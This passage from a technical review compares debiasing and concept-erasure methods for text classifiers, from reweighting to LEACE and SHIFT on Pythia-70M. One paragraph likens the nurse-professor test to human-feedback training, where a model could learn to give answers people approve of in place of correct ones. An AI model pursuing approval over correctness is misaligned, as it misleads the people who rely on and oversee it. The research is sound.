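| Link between dialect and sentiment, from 20% to 80% of happy tweets in African American English | Equal numbers of happy and sad tweets | All methods were steady except ordinary training and nullspace projection |
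| Share of happy tweets, from 20% to 80% | No link between dialect and sentiment | Reweighting and the global penalty did best; fairness varied little |
| Link between dialect and sentiment, from 10% to 90% | 90% of tweets happy | Reweighting and the global penalty did best; they and downsampling had steady fairness |
| Share of happy tweets, from 10% to 90% | A 90/10 link between dialect and sentiment | Reweighting and the global penalty did best; fairness was fairly steady except for ordinary training and nullspace projection |

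Reweighting and the global penalty, the two methods that even out the classes as well as the groups, perform best whenever the classes are uneven. If 90% of the training tweets are happy, an ordinary classifier learns to favour "happy" by nine to one before taking the text into account, but only half of the test tweets are happy. Downsampling, as used here, preserves the nine-to-one ratio, and the class-wise penalty compares groups only within a class, so neither corrects this preference. The advantage of reweighting and the global penalty is therefore partly due to the even classes in the test set, not better handling of dialect. It would probably shrink on a test set where 90% of tweets were happy.

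The methods ranked differently on the biographies. When Han and colleagues varied only the gender mix within occupations, most methods had similar accuracy, but downsampling was less accurate because it discarded so much data. The two adversarial methods did best overall. Han and colleagues attribute this to the adversaries ignoring the occupation label, which makes them unaffected by the number of occupations. The global penalty was less fair than the class-wise one because it also penalizes differences between occupations.

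When occupation sizes and gender mix varied together, the global penalty did best. Fairness improved as the cells approached equality, but overall accuracy did not, because the test set kept its natural proportions. Beyond that point, ordinary training became much less fair again.

How well the adversarial methods work depends on the setup. These sweeps used about 30,000 training biographies. On the full set of 257,000, Shen and colleagues found that adversarial training left the gap at 0.168, no better than ordinary training, while *Balancing out Bias* reports a reduction from 0.160 to 0.127. Both papers note that adversarial training later did better with more extensive tuning.

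The third task was to predict how positive 2,883 Facebook posts are on a scale from 1 to 9. Because these scores have no classes, Han and colleagues defined the cells by sorting the posts into equal-sized score bands. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in how well predictions correlated with human ratings. Nullspace projection, the weakest debiasing method on the tweets, did best here, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.70 and fairness from 85.2% to 88.5%. Han and colleagues suggest that a simple linear method suits such a small dataset. They also conclude that debiasing can substantially improve fairness on this task, but the other methods they list had fairness scores between 84.7% and 85.8%, about the same as ordinary training. Those methods' better distances come almost entirely from more accurate predictions. Downsampling, tested on a related score for the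 same posts, produced a correlation of zero.

No method won throughout. A ranking from one dataset at one imbalance is therefore poor evidence about which method to use elsewhere.

### Why a gap remains after balancing

If the link between dialect and sentiment were the only source of bias, ordinary training would be fairest when African American English made up 50% of the happy tweets and 50% of the sad ones. In the first sweep, Han and colleagues found that ordinary training was less fair at 50% than at 40%.

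This suggests that a classifier trained on equal cells is still biased towards labelling tweets in African American English as happy. At a share of 40%, dialect becomes weak evidence in the other direction and offsets some of that bias. The smaller gap then comes from two biases offsetting each other, and the share at which they cancel out would probably differ with another encoder or set of tweets.

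One possible cause is that balancing covers only labelled attributes. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of photographs in which equal numbers of men and women are cooking. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat children as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women across all photographs, the model will predict cooking too often for women. In the tweets, mentions of homework could have the same effect if they are common in sad tweets and in one dialect.

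Wang and colleagues tested balancing on two image datasets, COCO (objects) and imSitu (activities). They measured how much better a new classifier could guess gender from a model's outputs than from the correct labels with enough random errors added to match the model's performance. On COCO, the classifier did 9.9 points better with the outputs before balancing and 10.4 points better after. On imSitu, the difference was 20.5 points before and 21.6 after. Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Balancing COCO cut the training images from 22,826 to 6,156, and the outputs were detailed scores while the labels were only yes or no, so the scores could contain more information about gender even if the model's decisions were no more biased.

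A second possible cause is that the two groups express the same thing differently, so no single rule works best for both. *Balancing out Bias* offers some evidence. Balancing the tweets reduced the gap from 0.310 to 0.215. Han and colleagues then added a separate encoder for each dialect, selected by the tweet's dialect label, and the gap fell to 0.138. A single network with slightly more parameters still had a gap of 0.209, so size does not explain the improvement. The separate encoders helped only after balancing. On the skewed tweets, they raised the gap to 0.652 because the network could now use the dialect label directly as a shortcut.

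Bias can also come from pretraining. *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2024) distinguishes between the bias a model has after pretraining and the bias it learns from the fine-tuning data. The encoder never changes in the experiments above, so balancing the tweets cannot improve how it represents either dialect.

Finally, the labels may be less accurate for one group, as the emoji labels may be. Reweighting treats every label as correct, so it gives extra weight to wrong labels in small cells. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, used tweets where earlier research had found that annotators too often marked African American English as abusive. They made the two dialect groups the same size, then gave both the same mix of labels. After the second step, the rate of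 false "abusive" predictions rose from 8.9% to 10.7% for African American English and from 4.5% to 4.9% for the other group. Adversarial training then narrowed the gap, but partly by increasing errors on the other group.

### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

More recent experiments also find that equal shares are not always best. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, for tasks that included detecting toxic online comments. For some groups, accuracy was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only that group or none of it. For others, accuracy rose steadily with their share. A group's rarity in the original training data did not reliably predict whether its share mattered, and neither did poor initial accuracy or an uneven mix of labels.

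The distance between the model's representations of the two groups was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues prove that, for a fixed encoder, changing the groups' shares of the data can have little group-specific effect if their representations are nearly the same within each class. This is consistent with the tweet results, where dialect is easy to detect in DeepMoji's representations and ordinary training is very sensitive to the mix. But Alloula and colleagues varied how much data each group contributed, not how strongly the group predicted the label.

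Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied how common a shortcut was in the training data, though not a demographic shortcut. They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern, such as correct answers that always contained a date. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from pairs or ratings of better and worse answers. As in the 2022 evaluation, the best method depended on the task. Supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents, and the other two did better on maths. A larger share of misleading examples often lowered accuracy, but in some maths settings it made little difference or coincided with a small improvement.

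Fine-tuned models also fail when cells are empty. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one, then fine-tuned small instruction-following models. On a balanced test set, where the marker was uninformative, accuracy was about 51%, compared with 87% before fine-tuning. The original model could already classify the reviews, but fine-tuning made it rely on the marker instead. Their remedy removes the smaller components of the weight change from fine-tuning. It needs no group labels, so it avoids the division by zero. On four datasets with natural shortcuts, it reduced the gap between groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points, but with the perfect marker it helped only by returning the model to its original state.

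These three experiments support the finding that the effect of an imbalance depends on the model and the task. None of them compares the 2022 methods at several strengths of a demographic confound, and they don't show whether reweighting or the global penalty would still perform best on a fine-tuned language model.

Counting groups in the fine-tuning data may also miss the source of a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) traces how models' assumptions about the gender of people in different occupations change during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The fine-tuning texts contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but according to the paper, this surplus is too small to explain the shift.

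A prompted model has no task-specific training set to reweight, but a researcher can choose the examples in the prompt. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), including more positive examples when classifying women raised the share of women selected, eventually above that of men. This worked when the examples resembled the case being classified, but not when they were chosen at random. In one test in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024), examples with a controlled mix of groups and labels reduced the departure from equalized odds from 0.32 to 0.19 and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 72.3%. The baseline prompt had no examples, so some of the gain may come from having examples at all.

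Asking for fairness in the prompt seems less effective. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) found that prompted toxicity classifiers wrongly flagged comments about Muslims and Jews more often than comments about Christians, and that instructions to be fair did not solve the problem. On the biographies, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports a root-mean-square gap of 0.285 for Llama-3.1 without debiasing, compared with about 0.16 for the BERT classifiers trained on the imbalanced data, although noise in a small test set may account for some of the difference. One debiasing method in that comparison raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.1% but widened the gap to 0.304.

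## Erasing the attribute from a model's representations

Reweighting changes how much a classifier gains from using dialect or gender, but the encoder still represents them. Concept erasure removes information about the attribute from the representation before it reaches the final classifier. Erasure methods differ in what attribute information they remove and how much information about the main-task label they remove with it.

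### Adversarial training

Adversarial training works while the encoder is still learning. A second network, the adversary, receives the same representation as the sentiment classifier and learns to predict dialect from it. Elazar and Goldberg train the networks towards two goals at once:

$$\min_{adv}\; L(adv(h(x)), z), \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

L is the prediction error and λ is the weight on erasure. The adversary minimises its own error. The encoder and the sentiment classifier minimise the sentiment error, while the encoder also increases the adversary's error.

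A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets the two train against each other in a single training step. In the forward pass, the adversary receives the representation unchanged. In the backward pass, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The adversary's weights therefore change to predict dialect better, while the encoder changes in the direction that makes dialect harder for the adversary to predict.

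On tweets with equal cells, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new classifier with the adversary's architecture, on the encoder's output. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the attacker's was 56.0% on the same tweets. The attacker's accuracy was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used to train the encoder.

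An adversary at chance therefore shows only that one network failed to detect dialect while the encoder kept changing. The attacker's task was easier because its input stayed fixed. Overfitting does not explain the difference, because if the encoder had hidden dialect only in its own training tweets, attackers should have failed on those tweets, but they still recovered it for about 62% of them.

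Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. The attacker's chance level is 50% throughout this table:

| Training | Sentiment, equal cells | Dialect leakage, equal cells | Sentiment, 80/20 skew | Dialect leakage, 80/20 skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| One adversary, 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 | 65.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
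| Two adversaries | 62.4% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

Five adversaries left the least leakage, but with ten, the sentiment classifier could not learn its task. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

To locate the remaining information, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two trained encoders. Word embeddings from the five-adversary encoder with a recurrent layer from the unprotected one gave 67.8% leakage. The opposite combination gave 59.3%, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer. The tweets that attackers identified most reliably contained rarer words, which suggests that adversarial training updated those words' embeddings too few times.

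### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, starts from a finished encoder and needs no adversary:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from the representations. Its decision depends on the product w·x, where w is a list of weights, scaled to length one.
2. Replace every representation x with x − (w·x)w. The new vector has no component along w, so this classifier now gives every text the same score.
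3. Train another linear classifier on the new vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the larger group.
4. Retrain the last layer of the main-task classifier on the result.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because many directions each carry part of the information. In an experiment on word embeddings, removing ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gendered words to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

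The method protects only against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds on the word embeddings, a linear classifier predicted the attribute with 49.3% accuracy, but a network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, stayed at chance, so one classifier's failure to recover the attribute is weak evidence that others would fail.

For the tweets and biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the first step, training each linear classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class, such as nurses. A classifier trained on all occupations could predict gender from words that merely identify nurses, and the projection would then remove those words' influence. Among nurses alone, such words are weak predictors of gender, so the projection is more likely to preserve the information that identifies nurses.

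Their tweet experiment varied the skew while keeping both labels and both dialects balanced. The last two columns below are estimates for equal cells, based on the earlier formula for the effect of the test set. They assume that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets and that the gaps favoured the more common dialect in each class.

| Happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after | Estimated accuracy on equal cells, before | Estimated accuracy on equal cells, after |
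|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 | 73.4% | 61.2% |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 | 70.5% | 62.5% |

On equal cells, the estimated loss is 1 to 3 points under a weak skew and 8 to 12 under a strong one, so the projection seems to have removed more information about sentiment when the skew was strong. The result also depends on when the researchers stopped, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. At the 80/20 skew, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap and barely affected accuracy, while later rounds lowered both more sharply.

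They tested three representations of the biographies:

| Representation | Accuracy, before → after | Root-mean-square gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

With BERT, they used 300 rounds on 768-dimensional vectors, so the projection could remove up to 39% of the dimensions. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. With averaged word embeddings, it fell to 0.43, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues got 0.71 by removing names and pronouns.

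The words closest to the removed directions help explain the loss of accuracy. The first direction in the word embeddings mostly separates "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". The next has "midwifery" at its female end, and later ones have "cookbooks", "preschool" and "periodontal". A method that hides which nurses are women will also tend to hide specialisms such as midwifery.

### Closed-form linear erasure

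*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. It relies on the fact that linear classifiers trained with any standard convex loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when both groups have the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so every linear score then has the same average in both groups.

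Many transformations would make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling and rotating the space so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. It then removes the direction that covaries with the attribute and reverses the whitening:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (x - \mu)$$

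Here μ is the average representation, Σ is the covariance matrix and P is the projection onto the direction to be removed. With two groups, LEACE removes a single direction, and it does not need the main-task labels.

On the biographies with BERT, LEACE reduced the root-mean-square gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, a smaller loss of accuracy than nullspace projection caused. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Both classifiers used the same erased representations, in which gender was hidden from linear probes, so most of the improvement had come from using a classifier fitted to the original representations. The refitted classifier probably found gender differences within occupations, which LEACE does not specifically remove.

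LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit its formula. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on image representations using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On photographs of faces, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The mathematics requires this score, so it is not evidence of protection on other data. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder.

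### Why erasure costs more as the confound grows

A small model shows where the drawback comes from. It represents each tweet by two numbers, y for mood and z for dialect, each either +1 or −1. Under the 80/20 skew, y and z agree in 80% of tweets and differ in 20%, so their correlation is ρ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The best linear prediction of y from z is ρz. Subtracting it leaves y − ρz, which no longer covaries with z:

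$$E[(y - \rho z)\,z] = \rho - \rho = 0$$

LEACE replaces y with y − 0.6z and sets z to zero. In typical tweets, where mood and dialect agree, y − 0.6z is 0.4 for a happy tweet and −0.4 for a sad one. In atypical tweets, it is 1.6 for a happy tweet and −1.6 for a sad one. Erasure therefore changes the margin, the distance from the boundary at zero, from 1 to 0.4 for typical tweets and from 1 to 1.6 for atypical ones.

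Without noise, this costs nothing, because the sign still gives the mood. Real representations record mood imprecisely. If the first number is y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(margin), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares three classifiers under this assumption:

| Classifier | Typical tweets | Atypical tweets | Accuracy, 80/20 test | Accuracy, equal cells |
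|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses dialect optimally | 95.5% | 62.1% | 88.8% | 78.8% |
| Dialect erased across all tweets | 65.5% | 94.5% | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| Dialect erased within each mood | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Erasing dialect across all tweets makes the classifier fail mostly on typical tweets instead of atypical ones, with a gap almost as large as before. Erasing it separately within each mood avoids this. Among happy tweets, y is constant, so only the second number varies with dialect, and erasure leaves the noisy measure of mood intact. Fitting LEACE on tweets reweighted so that each combination of mood and dialect has equal weight would also preserve this measure, because mood and dialect would then be uncorrelated.

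When the test data has the same skew as the training data, erasing the attribute across all tweets does not reduce accuracy at 50/50, but reduces it by 2 points at 60/40, 8 at 70/30, 17 at 80/20 and 31 at 90/10. At a correlation of 1, y and z are identical, so y − z is zero and only noise remains. Linear erasure then cannot separate the task from the shortcut. SHIFT is an attempt to separate them without relying on the labels, by having a person choose which features to remove.

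The losses in the nullspace projection experiment also grew with the skew, from 1 to 17 points. This does not confirm the model, since the projection worked within classes and removed many directions. He and colleagues provide a closer test. They derive the same factors, 1 − β and 1 + β, for normally distributed linear scores, where β is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels. In the tweets, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

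The main experiment tests detection of a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition, and β is about 0.77. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. Before erasure, the classifier detected treated cases better than untreated ones by 0.063. Afterwards it detected them worse by 0.194, so the predicted reversal occurs in real data. A small neural network lost only 0.021 of AUROC, because LEACE had hidden the disease information from linear classifiers without destroying it.

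### What nonlinear erasure adds

Without noise, a nonlinear classifier could still recover dialect perfectly in this model after linear erasure, even though the covariance is zero. The value after erasure is 0.4, −0.4, 1.6 or −1.6, and each of these corresponds to one cell.

Erasure can even make an attribute easier to recover. The research organisation EleutherAI, which publishes code for LEACE, warns that a variant that uses each example's true attribute can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a representation contained only mood, coded as +1 or −1, from which one could guess dialect, z, coded the same way, with 80% accuracy. Subtracting 0.6z from each value would remove the covariance but make dialect perfectly recoverable. He and colleagues saw a similar effect on the X-rays with a method that subtracts the average difference between groups. The method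 raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure.

Nonlinear erasure aims to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute. Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. With suitable settings, the criterion's true value is zero only when two variables are independent. The method trains an encoder to reduce its output's dependence on the attribute while preserving dependence on the original representation and, in the supervised version, on the main-task label. It then re-expresses the output using functions that track the useful information but do not covary with the attribute. It repeats both steps many times because a single optimisation with competing goals tends to balance them poorly.

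Akbari and colleagues attacked each result with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most successful. These are the distances from chance that remained after the best earlier method:

| BERT representations | Dialect, sentiment task | Gender, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task, with main-task labels used in erasure | 13 points | 14 points |
| Frozen, without main-task labels | 9 points | 8 points |

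Obliviator brought the attacker's accuracy close to chance in all four cases. For frozen biographies, the attacker reached about 62%, 8 points above the chance level of 54%, but this may not indicate much hidden gender information because the same accuracy could be reached from occupation alone.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the BERT representation into a new one, and its decoder reconstructs the original from the new representation and the gender label. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder does not have to store it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence on gender, and uses no occupation labels.

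They compared their method with Obliviator at similar levels of gender recovery:

| Encoder | Gender recovery | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | about 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76.3% | about 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | about 66–74% |

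The higher Obliviator figures are for the supervised version. The Llama comparison uses a weaker level of erasure than the others, so its 81% does not show that Llama retains the most occupation information when gender is fully hidden. On the dialect-sentiment benchmark with BERT, the autoencoder preserved more sentiment accuracy than Obliviator at low leakage, again without using sentiment labels.

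The theory behind the autoencoder assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute. A confounded benchmark violates this assumption by design. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it is then impossible to erase the attribute completely and still keep all of that information, but they report a simulation in which small violations did little harm.

On test tweets with the 80/20 skew, a classifier whose predictions are fully independent of dialect can be at most 70% accurate. Such a classifier labels the same share q of tweets as happy in both dialects. In African American English, 80% of the tweets are happy, so at least |0.8 − q| of the predictions are wrong. In Standard American English, 20% are happy, so at least |q − 0.2| are wrong. The average of these two error rates is at least 30% for any q. With a 90/10 skew, the accuracy limit is 60%.

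The limit on accuracy after erasure is much higher for the biographies, between 85% and 92% by a similar calculation from their overall gender shares. The classifiers discussed here don't reach that range even without erasure, so the accuracy lost on the biographies is mostly not a mathematical necessity. Consistent with this, Akbari and colleagues found that supervised erasure caused only a mild loss of occupation accuracy with DeepSeek representations. They conclude that the trade-off may reflect how a particular model has mixed gender and occupation information.

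The trade-off also worsened as they increased the dialect skew to 80/20. They attribute this to the skewed sample giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. That bias may contribute, but the limit above applies even when the estimate is exact.

### Does erasure make the predictions fair?

Many papers treat low leakage as a form of fairness. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) describes leakage as a measure of how fair the representations themselves are. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) uses a combined score that gives half the weight to accuracy and a quarter each to the TPR gap and leakage.

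Elazar and Goldberg offer a proof that zero leakage of an attribute guarantees demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. The proof assumes that the two labels are equally common and that the two groups are equally common. It also needs label and group to be independent, as they are when every combination of label and group is equally common. The first step, from zero leakage to demographic parity, is sound.

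The proof then derives equalized odds from demographic parity. When the cells are equal in size, demographic parity means that the rates of "happy" predictions for happy and sad tweets add up to the same total in both dialects. The proof concludes that the individual rates must match too, which does not follow. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of happy tweets and 30% of sad tweets "happy" in one dialect, and 70% and 50% in the other. Both totals are 120%. A representation consisting only of this prediction would contain no information about dialect, yet the TPR gap would be 0.2 in both classes.

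He and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the representation records only whether the label (mood) and the attribute (dialect) differ. If every combination of mood and dialect is equally common, one can't infer anything about dialect from this representation without also knowing the mood. Yet a classifier that predicted happy for "same" and sad for "different" could be right about every tweet in one dialect and wrong about every tweet in the other.

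A representation guarantees equalized odds if dialect cannot be recovered from it within each class. Predictions based on it then cannot depend on dialect among happy tweets or among sad ones, however skewed the data is. To test whether dialect is recoverable within classes, a researcher has to train a separate attacker for each class or give the attacker the main-task label.

With a confound, erasing the attribute overall conflicts with erasing it within each class. He and colleagues prove that if label and attribute are associated, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the label must reveal the attribute within at least one class. On tweets with the 80/20 skew, for example, a classifier can reach the 70% limit after perfect erasure by calling half of each dialect happy. This satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, because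 the classifier gets every atypical tweet right but only 62.5% of typical ones, a gap of 0.375 in each class.

In the noisy model, a researcher who chose the erasure method with less leakage would get the larger TPR gap. After erasure across all tweets, the sign of the remaining value matches the dialect only 54% of the time, but the gap is 0.29. After erasure within each mood, the sign matches the dialect 70% of the time, but the gap is zero.

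The X-ray experiment has the same pattern in its leakage scores. He and colleagues modified LEACE to remove the directions that covary with the attribute within each class, at most two when label and attribute are both binary:

| AUROC on chest X-rays | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Recovering the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
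| Recovering the tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

A test on all patients together would make the modified version look as if it leaks more of the attribute. Within each diagnosis, the two versions leak about the same amount, and the modified one detects the disease much better. Neither version stops a nonlinear attacker from recovering the attribute. The modified version's benefit also depends on a strong confound. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the face photographs, most of them weakly associated, its loss of accuracy was not significantly smaller in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons.

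There is less direct evidence for text. On the biographies, the refitted LEACE classifier had a gap of 0.158, so a large gap can remain after linear leakage has been removed. In Han and colleagues' evaluation on the skewed tweets, adversarial training cut the gap from 0.392 to 0.096, although Elazar and Goldberg had found that such training leaves dialect recoverable. The encoders differed, so these results only suggest that a small gap and some leakage can coexist. Akbari and colleagues found that both the TPR gap and the departure from demographic parity shrank as Obliviator erased dialect. But they used the unbalanced version of the tweets, where the strength of the confound is unknown, and the two measures need not conflict when the confound is weak.

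*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) instead calls the TPR gap a poor indicator of fairness when label and attribute are correlated, because debiasing would then reduce main-task performance. This is a better argument against overall erasure than against the TPR gap, since a perfect classifier has no TPR gap but violates demographic parity on such data.

Erasure within classes is limited because the researcher must know the task in advance. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee equalized odds for arbitrary tasks, even if its designer knows the distribution of the data. For example, erasing gender from representations of biographies within each occupation could still leave gender detectable within the classes of another task, such as predicting seniority.

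## When gender predicts the occupation perfectly

The debiasing methods in the previous sections work best when the training data contain some examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) left out all such examples. They then tested whether a person could remove the shortcut by inspecting a classifier's internal features and switching some of them off.

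### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues drew two sets of labelled biographies from Bias in Bios. The training set, which they call ambiguous, contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Because the confound is perfect, a classifier that detects gender fits the training labels as well as one that detects occupation, and there are no exceptions for reweighting to emphasize. The two classifiers differ only on the balanced set, where the gender classifier would get every female professor and every male nurse wrong and score 50%.

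According to Marks and colleagues, nearly all earlier methods need "disambiguating" labelled data, in which the unintended signal predicts the label less well than the intended one. A dataset with even a few labelled male nurses would qualify. Such data may not exist if, for instance, the examples of each class come from a different source.

They also see a parallel with training advanced language models on human feedback. If people rate a model's answers on tasks easy enough to judge correctly, they approve of the good answers and reject the bad ones, so "give good answers" and "give answers that people approve of" fit the ratings equally well. On harder tasks, where people can't always spot a bad answer, the two goals can lead to different behaviour, but the training data contain no such cases. The nurse and professor test creates the same ambiguity on a small scale, with gender in place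 of approval.

Marks and colleagues conclude that the basic problem with an unintended signal is that nobody intended it, however well it predicts the labels. Their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), therefore relies on a person to judge which features are relevant to the task.

### Features a person can read

A person can judge the parts of a model only if those parts are understandable. Individual neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder provides a different set of parts. It is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

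$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here x is the list of activations for one token, v<sub>i</sub> is the fixed direction that represents feature i, and f<sub>i</sub>(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε(x) is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activation of the features, so most features are inactive on any given token.

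Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model, on about 2 billion tokens of general text. They used a separate autoencoder for the word embeddings and for each main component of every layer. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. In the residual stream, the running representation that passes from layer to layer, an average of 54 to 108 features are active per token, depending on the layer. The autoencoders fail to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person can't interpret that part.

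Raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety scored the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most for the biographies averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

### The four steps of SHIFT

The classifier in this test is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, which itself stays frozen. For each biography, the researchers average the activations at the end of the penultimate layer over all tokens and train a logistic regression on the result. They then apply SHIFT:

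1. **Find the influential features.** The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when the feature is set to zero. The error is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Measuring this separately for hundreds of thousands of features would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. They add up the effects over the tokens of each biography, average over biographies and keep the features with large effects. This left 67 features.
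2. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the passages of general text where the feature is most active, and at the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is switched off. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers marked it as irrelevant to the task. Another responded to nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.
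3. **Switch off the irrelevant features.** The researchers set these 55 features to zero inside the language model. The probe's weights stay the same.
4. **Retrain the probe, if desired.** The researchers train the probe again on the same male professors and female nurses, using activations from the edited model.

Retraining the probe can repair damage to the occupation signal, but it also tests the edit severely. Gender still predicts every training label, so if the edited activations contain an easily usable trace of gender, the new probe is likely to rely on it.

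### Results on Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues report each classifier's occupation accuracy, gender accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the balanced set. To compute gender accuracy, they count the answer "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Gender accuracy differs from leakage, which is whether gender can be recovered from the activations. The classifier trained on balanced data scores 49.4%, even though it uses the same unedited activations from which the original classifier learned to recognise gender.

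Because the four cells are equal in size, the first two figures also determine how well a classifier does on typical biographies (male professors and female nurses) and atypical ones (female professors and male nurses). In percentages,

$$\text{typical} = \text{occupation} + \text{gender} - 50, \qquad \text{atypical} = \text{occupation} - \text{gender} + 50$$

The table includes these calculated values:

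| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Typical (calculated) | Atypical (calculated) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Best 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Best 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
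| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
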